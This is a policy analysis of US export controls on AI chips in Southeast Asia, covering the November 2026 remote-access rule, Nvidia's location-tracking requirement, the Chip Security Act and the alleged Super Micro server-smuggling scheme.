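Export controls mainly cover goods that cross a border or change hands. Suppose an AI company in Hangzhou rents 1,000 chips in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Its engineers upload their data, start a training run remotely and download the finished model weights. The chips stay in Johor and still belong to the data center. Only the weights enter China, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced its one control on weights.

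The BIS opinions of 2009 and 2014 left such rentals outside the export rules. BIS treated software similarly, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. It did not count a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export if the user could not download the program and received no license key or controlled technology. That makes sense for ordinary software, because the program is the valuable part and the user never gets it. With AI chips, however, the valuable part is often the model trained on them, which the customer can download.

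The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was stricter about buying chips than about renting them. By 2026, a seller needed a license to supply any advanced chip to a company with a Chinese parent, even a subsidiary in Malaysia, but that subsidiary could rent thousands of chips from a nearby data center. In its January 2026 H200 rule, BIS required exporters to list a Chinese cloud company's remote users in China, Russia and six other places. US law did not generally require such a list from a Malaysian neocloud, even one with chips newer than the H200.

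The industry generally read the rules as allowing a Malaysian cloud company to rent advanced chips to most Chinese customers. A company that turned them away did so because of its own policy, a contract or a license condition such as the training ban at Microsoft's Emirati facility. Most neoclouds had little reason to refuse, because Chinese AI companies wanted large amounts of compute and could not easily get it at home.

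### How much Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia

No reliable public count of these rentals exists. Alibaba is the best-documented large customer, and its commitment helped Megaspeed raise billions of dollars. Most of the evidence for the region as a whole comes from people in the business.

*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) cites a Shanghai-based source who used to manage a data center project in Malaysia. The source said some operators had signed electricity deals well ahead of demand and reserved half the capacity for Chinese clients. He said up to half of the future capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" under the new US rule. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it covers planned capacity rather than chips in use. The plans may also have been inflated, since the source said operators could lock in cheap power and still come out ahead after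 paying a penalty for not using it.

Lenders seem to have feared something similar. Bankers said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stopped, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). But the story appeared during the Megaspeed scandal, three days before BIS released the rule, so some lenders may have been pausing deals that had nothing to do with Chinese customers.

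Even a small Chinese share of Malaysia's data center capacity would be a lot of compute. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country's trade minister counts 117 data centers, including planned projects, with a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts. One percent of that power would run roughly 80,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at the ratio Just Security used for the Emirati campus. But not all of this capacity is for AI. Industry sources told Mustaffa that Malaysian data centers also host social media and online shopping.

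### The remote-access license

On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that took effect three days later. It requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows that they will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The rule does not require a license for the rental itself. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Indirect access counts too, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a middleman.

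If a data center takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a license. Morrison Foerster points out that the requirement applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. It also applies to American chips inside a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value. BIS will review applications case by case, so it has not banned these rentals.

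Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Losing access to the next generation of chips may deter a growing neocloud more than a fine would, but it matters less to an owner that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

Compute is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and its newer B200 about 36,000, so it takes roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s to reach the threshold. The B200s would need about one megawatt of power.

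This limit is low enough to stop a single data center from training a frontier model for a Chinese customer without a license. A training run of 10^26 calculations, the size at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take 760 H200s about ten years at 40% of their top speed. But the limit still leaves enough computing power to train smaller models. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on comparable hardware, which 760 H200s could supply in five months.

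BIS adds up the compute across "linked" data centers, meaning sites whose operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Otherwise, an operator could divide one large cluster among several buildings and have each counted separately. But a Chinese developer could still rent 700 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators and have 7,000 chips without a remote-access license. The operators wouldn't know about each other's rentals unless the developer told them. Training one model across the ten sites would be slow and difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but running a finished model for users would be easy because each site can answer requests on its own.

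### Recommender systems and customer checks

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the video that plays next, are exempt. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security than frontier AI. The exemption spares a large, mostly harmless business, but the same chips can train a recommender and, hours later, a language model. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, does both. A data center that rents it 2,000 chips for recommendations will have to trust the stated purpose or monitor the machines closely enough to tell the difference.

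Silicon Graphics accepted a Russian laboratory's word that it would use a handful of computers to model water pollution. Those computers stayed in one place. A cloud customer's stated purpose is even harder to rely on, because the customer can change what it is running within minutes.

BIS also requires "robust due diligence" from data centers, chip exporters and foreign foundries. They must look for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This is broader than the license requirement, which depends on where a company is headquartered. If Chinese investors hold 30% of a Singapore company, the company may not need a license to rent chips, but the data center still has to find those investors and judge whether the real parent is in China.

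These checks were mostly voluntary for cloud companies before November. The law now requires them, but the same companies still carry them out and still have a financial incentive to accept the customer. BIS will not normally learn of a Chinese tenant unless the data center operator or its supplier looks for one and reports it.

### The country license for Malaysia, Singapore and three others

BIS also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Sellers now need a license for these countries even if they know of nothing suspicious. The secretary of commerce can add countries to the list.

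Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but the seller must report the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). That is stricter than in the United Arab Emirates, where BIS did not ask for regular reports on the American companies it approved in July. But BIS receives a monthly report after the sale has happened, so it can't use the report to stop that shipment.

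The exemption also depends on sellers correctly identifying American companies. *For Compliance Teams* (Kenyon 2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that Nvidia was still selling its most advanced chips to companies that appeared to be American-owned but were controlled by Chinese entities. Nvidia listed some of them as "preferred" or "elite" partners. A company whose ultimate parent is in China would not qualify for the exemption, but for exempt sales the seller has to discover the parent.

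A qualifying American company can receive the chips without a country license, but it still needs a remote-access license if it rents too many of them to Chinese customers.

### A worked example: a Chinese parent behind a Singapore customer

Suppose that a data center in Johor orders 2,000 H200s from a server builder in Taiwan. A Singapore company wants to rent some of them, and its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. The data center has no other Chinese customers, and the Singapore company is not building a recommender system. The licenses depend on who owns the data center and how many chips the customer rents:

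| Data center's owner | H200s rented | Country license | Remote-access license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian | 1,000 (15.8 million TPP) | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian | 700 (11.1 million TPP) | Yes | No |
| American | 1,000 | No, but the seller reports the sale | Yes |
| American | 700 | No, but the seller reports the sale | No |

If the Singapore company bought the servers instead of renting them, the seller would need a license to sell even one, because the buyer's parent company is in Hangzhou.

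The server builder has to find out who owns the data center and whether it will serve Chinese companies. It probably can't answer the second question without help from the data center's operator. The operator has to ask the Singapore company who its owners are. Singapore's company registry will show the direct shareholder, which may be a holding company in a third country that reveals little about its own owners. A careful operator would then ask for more documents and refuse the customer if the answers didn't make sense.

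If the Singapore company becomes a customer of the data center a year after the chips arrive, the server builder could not have known about it and has done nothing wrong. The data center would have to get the remote-access license before providing more than the permitted amount of compute.

Now suppose the Singapore company lied to the data center about its shareholders. The remote-access requirement depends on what each company knew at the time of the transaction. If the server builder and the data center asked sensible questions and had no reason to doubt the answers, they should not be liable. They could be liable if they ignored warning signs, such as a company in Hangzhou paying the bills. Once the data center learns the truth, it has to stop providing access or get a license.

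The Singapore company is the main culprit. Export law forbids anyone to mislead BIS, even indirectly, so a false shareholder list that ended up in the server builder's license application would be its own violation. BIS could put the company and its parent on the Entity List, and American prosecutors could charge the managers. But the U.S. could not easily arrest anyone in Hangzhou, and the parent would keep any model it had trained.

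The American data center is the harder case because it needs no country license, so BIS might never see a customer list before the chips arrive. If the data center's operator believed the false list, nobody would apply for a remote-access license either. The operator's own screening would be the main barrier, as it was before the rule.

### Objections from industry and host governments

Companies' first complaint is uncertainty. BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, which it will accept until January 19, 2027. The day after the rule's release, Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data center company Digital Realty, said it was "still an interim rule" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). A company planning a data center that will operate for decades can't be sure the threshold will last through the winter.

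Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. This could be honest compliance, because separate machines are easier to count, or a way to keep each site just below 12 million TPP.

The law firm is more critical of the claims by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about the legality of earlier data center deals with Chinese customers, which it calls "contestable". Operators had relied on the 2009 opinion. As recently as May 2026, BIS assured "bona fide operators" of data centers that they could keep using their chips until further notice if they otherwise followed the export rules. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), noted that BIS did not define "bona fide". A company that tried to comply in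 May could reasonably feel that BIS had changed the standard in November, although the 90-day period gives it some time to adjust.

Host governments worry more about investment. Data centers and cloud computing made up about 35% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. He said projects with many Chinese customers or no clear way to comply could struggle to find funding.

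None of the governments has openly refused to cooperate. Singapore replied that it did not condone companies using their association with the country to break other countries' laws. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China and would scrutinize data centers more closely. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects. Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply, though Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that he was waiting for official details from Washington before notifying them.

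On December 1, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, accepted American conditions on American companies but rejected any that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking mostly about chips made in Malaysia, not American chips rented there. Still, his statement suggests that Malaysia will not do everything the US government wants about Chinese-owned businesses, and American investigators may need Malaysia's help with a Chinese-owned data center tenant.

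China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

There is also a security argument for allowing rentals. A cloud company can cut off a customer in Johor within minutes and can see roughly how much compute it uses. The US government cannot switch off an H200 that an exporter has sold to a company in Shenzhen, and BIS approved almost 880,000 chips for sale to Chinese companies in the months before it restricted rentals. If Chinese companies are going to use American chips at all, renting them abroad is probably safer than buying them. But this argument holds only if the cloud company is willing to cut off a profitable customer and knows when it should, and even then it cannot take back a model the customer has already trained.

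### Supporters' replies and the problem of enforcement

The rule's supporters mostly argue that remote access and physical shipments should be treated consistently. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around restrictions that already applied to shipments. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule showed America was "serious about closing dangerous export control loopholes". Consistency is a good reason to cover rentals, but it doesn't address the complaints about the threshold or the lack of consultation.

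The exemptions are a better answer to the economic objection. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion each from China and Singapore. American companies can keep building there without a country license, and Malaysian companies can still apply for a license.

Enforcement is the weaker part of their case. An inspector can count the servers in Johor but can't tell by looking at them who is logged in. Ang reports that Indonesian officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary's office at the FBI's request and found racks with no chips in them. If officials raided a data center that secretly served a Chinese company, they would find no chips missing. To identify the customer, investigators would need the account records, payment records and activity logs, which the operator holds under another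 country's law.

BIS has tried to get host governments to help. It promised to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and threatened them with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. The threat may work on countries that sell a lot to the United States. After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia arranged to tell data center operators not to host them, lease space to them or provide them services. A chipmaker's private ban could not have produced that order. But the order applied to companies that BIS had already named, and a new shell company would not be on the list.

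BIS has to enforce the rule but did not write it. It announced that the text came from the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The White House may simply have wanted a stricter rule than BIS would have produced. Yet BIS will have to judge the license applications, decide which data centers count as "linked" and investigate front companies, and insiders have already accused the Commerce Department of letting smuggling cases lapse.

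### The Remote Access Security Act

The House had passed a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but the Senate does not appear to have passed it. BIS based the November rule on the 2018 act as it stands, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

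The bill would still be useful because it would make one legal argument against BIS much harder to win. BIS controls rentals through its rules on the chips, so a data center that bought its chips legally could argue in court that it exported and transferred nothing when a new customer logged in. BIS could respond that its rules can treat a change in how a chip is used as a transfer, but its own opinions from 2009 and 2014 would support the data center's argument.

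But it would not force BIS to use the power. BIS could raise the threshold after the comment period, or decide not to enforce the rule, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. In either case, the operator of a data center with several thousand chips would again decide for itself how to handle a Chinese customer.

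## Tracking where chips are: Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

It is easier to check where a chip is than who is renting it, because the chip itself can provide evidence. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use software that verifies where their chips are. Days later, Congress was close to passing a similar measure, the Chip Security Act, which would order the Commerce Department to require a safeguard against diversion on advanced AI chips that go abroad.

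### How a chip can show where it is

Delay-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, advanced AI chips already contain the main ingredient, a unique cryptographic key with which each chip can prove its identity. A check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted.
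2. The chip signs the number with its own private key and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip and not from another one closer by.
4. The server measures how long the round trip took and works out the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so

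**d ≤ 200,000 × t ÷ 2**

where d is the distance in kilometers and t is the round-trip time in seconds. The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back.

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 4 milliseconds, it can't be more than 400 km away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds. A 4-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but not Singapore or parts of Sumatra, which are within 400 km.

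Real replies take longer than the minimum because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delays. This makes a chip look farther away than it is, but Malaysia is far enough from China to allow for a large error. If a chip in Johor took 15 milliseconds to answer, the server could still place it within 1,500 km of itself. But Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so only a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds would prove that a chip there had not crossed the border.

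The server also has to be fairly near the chip. A server in California could not show that a chip was in Malaysia rather than China, because Shenzhen is closer to California than Kuala Lumpur is. The method therefore needs a network of landmark servers near where data centers cluster.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' built-in software would cost under $1 million to develop and that the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is less than 2% of what Megaspeed's GB300 imports cost in November 2025. Paying people to investigate suspicious results would add to the total, but cost is not a serious objection. A rudimentary version of the system already works on Nvidia's H100.

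### What the method misses

This method works only when a chip is switched on and connected to a network. It would not have located the 600,000 H200s that sat in Hong Kong warehouses in November 2026 or the servers that inspectors reportedly found in sealed crates in Malaysia.

A smuggler has no reason to let a smuggled chip respond to location checks, so a missing response has to count as a warning sign. This requires a list of the chips that should respond, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry that ties each chip to a location. Some chips will fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as a hardware fault. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a company with 17,544 chips, the number that Megaspeed imported in one month, would lose about 80 a year to ordinary failures.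 If thousands never came online, BIS would have good reason to send an inspector.

The results also depend on the keys and servers being secure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify the chip's private key as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. They thought chips would probably need better tamper protection first. Someone who took over a landmark server could also falsify its measurements.

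Someone could also interfere with the connection to disguise a chip's location. Slowing a reply is easy, but it makes the chip look suspiciously distant. Making the chip look closer is harder, because even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal needs about 17 milliseconds to travel from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back. Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast connections could still make a chip seem to be somewhere else. This is probably a greater danger for a system that estimates location from typical delays than for one that strictly applies the physical limit.

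Location verification is useful mainly against smuggling out of third countries, because it shows where a chip is but not who is using it. If a company in Hangzhou rents a server in Johor, the check correctly shows the server in Johor. The method would be even less useful for the H200s that BIS approved for China, because a chip located in Shenzhen could be with an approved buyer or in a military laboratory in the same city.

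### From optional tool to requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centers and can also indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. In May 2026 Nvidia was still promoting the free tool mainly as a way to manage large numbers of chips, keep them healthy and check them for tampering.

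As long as Nvidia's software was optional, it could do little to stop smuggling, because a company planning to send its chips to China would not install it.

Nvidia changed this in November 2026, as the Megaspeed scandal grew. Early that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the software.

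**Coverage.** Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips and that the number was growing. That is about as many as Megaspeed alone could have bought with its $4.6 billion, and a fifth of what the UAE may buy in a year. The requirement should raise the total considerably, but it does not cover American neoclouds or foreign companies that buy chips for their own use. If CBS News is right that some of Nvidia's apparently American partners were under Chinese control, the exception for American companies could be a serious gap.

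Fleet Intelligence infers a chip's location from communication delays and from telemetry, the operating data that servers send automatically, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia has not made clear who stores the records. It offers the tool as a managed service, and Avellar and Grunewald report that it runs the servers that measure the delays, so Nvidia probably holds at least some of the records. But Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify their chips "for BIS audits", which suggests that BIS will see a customer's records on request rather than through a live feed.

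Who holds the records matters legally. If Nvidia can see that a neocloud's chips have stopped reporting, it will struggle to claim that it had no "knowledge" of a possible diversion when it fills the next order. That should make Nvidia more careful, but it also gives Nvidia a reason to prefer that the customer keep the data.

The announcement of the requirement included no penalty for neoclouds that refuse. In Southeast Asia, they would apparently miss out on official partner status. That may be a weak threat, since Megaspeed kept that status and found other sellers long after Nvidia's own ban.

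The prospect of an export license may be a stronger incentive. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a regional hub in Malaysia. He worried that the new US rules were "vilifying an entire region" and slowing honest customers. But he said in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that his company would readily promise to use the tool if this helped customers get approved for chips. He is only one reseller, but G42 responded to the same incentive when it discarded its Huawei equipment.

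### The new compliance posts

Nvidia announced several management changes along with the software requirement, building on a new board committee for national security and export controls:

- a chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board, and for whom Nvidia was still considering outside candidates;
- a chief security officer, who will report directly to the chief executive;
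- a vice president for global intelligence, who will lead a team with government experience and also report to the chief executive.

The compliance officer could make the most difference. Jensen Huang did not volunteer information to the board about his relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive. A compliance officer with direct access to the directors could at least have told them about a doubtful customer without going through him. The intelligence team, which will assess the security risks of Nvidia's products and customers, has no such second line of reporting.

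Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after shipment, and it backed legislation to give the November remote-access rule a firmer legal basis. According to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg's reporters saw a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Huang was due to answer lawmakers' questions the next day. The timing doesn't make the changes insincere, but Nvidia had the software for almost a year before requiring anyone to use it.

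### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton sponsors the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill. The bill's wording has become less strict about location.

An August 2025 version of the bill from the House Rules Committee (2025) would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that each covered chip have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The department would also have to impose a duty to notify on everyone with a license or other authorization for such chips. PolicySoup's *Chip Security Act* summarizes this as a duty to report credible signs of diversion or tampering. The department would then spend a year studying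 whether chips should have further security features.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 still has a one-year deadline but has a broader requirement. Chips must have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that delay-based verification is only one of about four options, which also include periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site. The Commerce Department decides which to use. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also objects that a data center could prepare for audits held at regular intervals.

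If Rehman's reading is correct, the department could satisfy the law without remotely measuring any chip's location. Nvidia's own requirement would then be stricter on this point than the legal minimum.

The committee voted 42 to 0 for the bill, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Leaders in both chambers later agreed to attach it, with two other export control bills, to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Scott endorsed the three bills on December 3, the day Huang testified before his committee.

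*Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, reported on December 9 that the negotiated text of the defense bill, released the day before, includes the Chip Security Act. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill, and Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt the new controls within days. Negotiators may have changed the act's wording since March.

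### Nvidia's objections and the sponsors' replies

Nvidia's main public objection in 2025 was about security. After some policymakers proposed switches that could disable exported chips remotely, the company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and ..." because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

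This is a good argument against a remote off switch, since an enemy who seized control of it could shut down chips used by hospitals and banks as well as by smugglers. It is much weaker against location checks, because a landmark server only sends the chip a number and times the answer, and cannot turn the chip off. Any new function gives attackers something to probe, but Nvidia evidently considers that risk acceptable, since it now wants neoclouds to run software that checks location. It has also made Fleet Intelligence open source, so outsiders can look for hidden functions.

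The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who worked on the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, told MIT Technology Review that their private reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He acknowledged that they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

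Nvidia's November announcement supports Foster's claim that the company can build such a system, but it doesn't settle whether the system would work against people trying to defeat it. A tool that reliably locates honest customers' chips may fail against a smuggler who controls the building, the network and the server. The association was right that nobody had tested location checks under those conditions on a large scale, though the March version allows for this by calling only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate".

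Huizenga answered the industry's complaints partly by stressing its role in shaping the bill. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, he said the text had benefited from companies' feedback and the Trump administration's technical help, and that it supported the administration's AI Action Plan. Rehman suspects that the same industry pressure is why the deadlines grew longer after May 2025.

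Foster wants to go further, and told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would propose a law requiring advanced chips to have a license to operate. A system would verify the license before a chip could connect. That would come much closer to the remote control that Nvidia opposes, so the company's objection about hackers would deserve more weight.

### What a legal duty adds

The table compares Nvidia's requirement with the versions of the act from August 2025 and March 2026.

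| Question | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose chips does it cover? | Nvidia's | Those of any maker, if they are on the export control list |
| Which owners does it cover? | Neoclouds outside the United States | Any recipient abroad |
| How must they verify chips? | Fleet Intelligence | A method that the Commerce Department chooses |
| Must anyone report diversion to the government? | No published duty beyond existing law | Yes, license holders, in the August 2025 version |
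| Who can weaken it? | Nvidia | Congress, or the Commerce Department within the limits of the act |

A law would treat competing chipmakers alike. A neocloud that dislikes Nvidia's software can ask AMD for chips instead, so Nvidia risks losing sales by being strict. This may be one reason it left the software optional for so long. If the law also required a comparable mechanism for AMD's chips, neither company would gain from being less strict.

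The two requirements differ more for resold chips. Nvidia's applies to a type of customer, and a smuggler can pose as another type, such as an engineering firm that wants servers for its own office. The act's would apply to the chip itself each time it crossed a border or changed hands abroad, so it would also bind a Malaysian reseller that has no agreement with Nvidia. But chips already in foreign data centers would not be covered until somebody sold or moved them, and the Commerce Department would have up to a year to act on new ones.

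A reporting duty would matter because a chipmaker may at first keep bad news private. Nvidia's figures for US officials left out 50,000 of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners. A duty to report signs of diversion would have entitled officials to that kind of information without a subpoena. But the August 2025 wording might not have covered the Megaspeed sales, because the duty applied to people with a license or other authorization, and Megaspeed's suppliers needed no license. Since November 2026, most sales to Malaysian and Singaporean companies have required one, so the license requirement and the reporting duty would reinforce each other.

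Tracking can also make existing penalties more effective. If a reseller charges 50% more for a server than it cost, the maximum civil fine is a deterrent only if BIS catches more than one such sale in six. Tracking could raise the detection rate above that level. Nvidia can help detect these sales but has no power to fine the resellers.

The Chip Security Act would be harder to abandon than Nvidia's promise. Nvidia made its announcement at the height of a scandal, and once the hearings were over it could exempt a large customer or make the tool optional again. Anthropic narrowed its own security standard by amending a footnote, whereas Congress would have to pass another law to repeal the act. The Commerce Department could still weaken the act in practice by choosing an undemanding method or by failing to investigate chips that stop reporting their location. The department's own investigators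 have complained that smuggling cases died there.

The sponsors also see tracking as a partial replacement for strict licensing. One finding in the original bill, the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), was that better detection could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to more partner countries. Loosening licensing in this way is reasonable where the main danger is that chips will leave the country they were shipped to. BIS could approve a Thai university's order more quickly if it knew that daily checks would confirm the chips were still in Bangkok. The same approach suits a neocloud poorly if it may be renting to Chinese customers, because location checks cannot detect them.

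## Inspections and independent auditors: the Super Micro case and what it teaches

Location software can't find a server that is switched off, so somebody still has to check in person. American prosecutors allege that smugglers prepared for such inspections in 2025 by filling warehouses with fake servers. Prosecutors say the real ones, made by the Californian company Super Micro and containing Nvidia chips, had already gone to China.

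### The alleged scheme

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men in March 2026. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro and was a senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route:

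1. Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.
2. Super Micro shipped the servers to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. It had assembled many of them in the United States.
3. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.
4. The defendants and Company-1's executives produced false records to convince Super Micro that the servers were staying with Company-1.

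Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure that news reports often give as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors put a figure on only part of the diversion, alleging that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $300,000 each, that would be about 1,700 servers, or 13,600 chips. Megaspeed was also buying heavily in those weeks, and the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline may explain the timing of both.

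### The company's checks and the government's

Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor, managing who could see what during audits, and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

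When Super Micro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, the warehouse held dummy servers, which were non-working replicas of Super Micro's products. Prosecutors say the defendants staged thousands of them during the scheme.

The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection in December 2025. Beforehand, Sun and a broker allegedly loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, moved them onto the dummies, and packed the dummies in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them at work. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. Prosecutors call the staging an "attempt" to pass the inspection. They did not make clear in their March announcement whether the Commerce officer was fooled, or explain what started the investigation.

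If the allegations are true, Super Micro's compliance staff saw the danger, but more powerful colleagues got around them. This raises doubts about the reforms Nvidia announced in November, because direct access to the board helps a compliance officer less when a board member is involved in the smuggling.

The case doesn't show that government inspectors are much better than the company's auditors. A federal officer visited only after Company-1 had spent about $2.5 billion, and the smugglers thought the dummy servers they had used for the auditors would also fool the government.

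### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). His plea makes it harder to dispute that a scheme existed, but it doesn't prove the case against Liaw, who denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Chang is still at large.

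On December 8, five days after Jensen Huang told senators he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips, prosecutors tied the case to Megaspeed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) adds a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that the group diverted servers to China partly for Megaspeed and its customers. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the US attorney said some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao, a Chinese citizen and a fugitive, allegedly used his own companies to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants.

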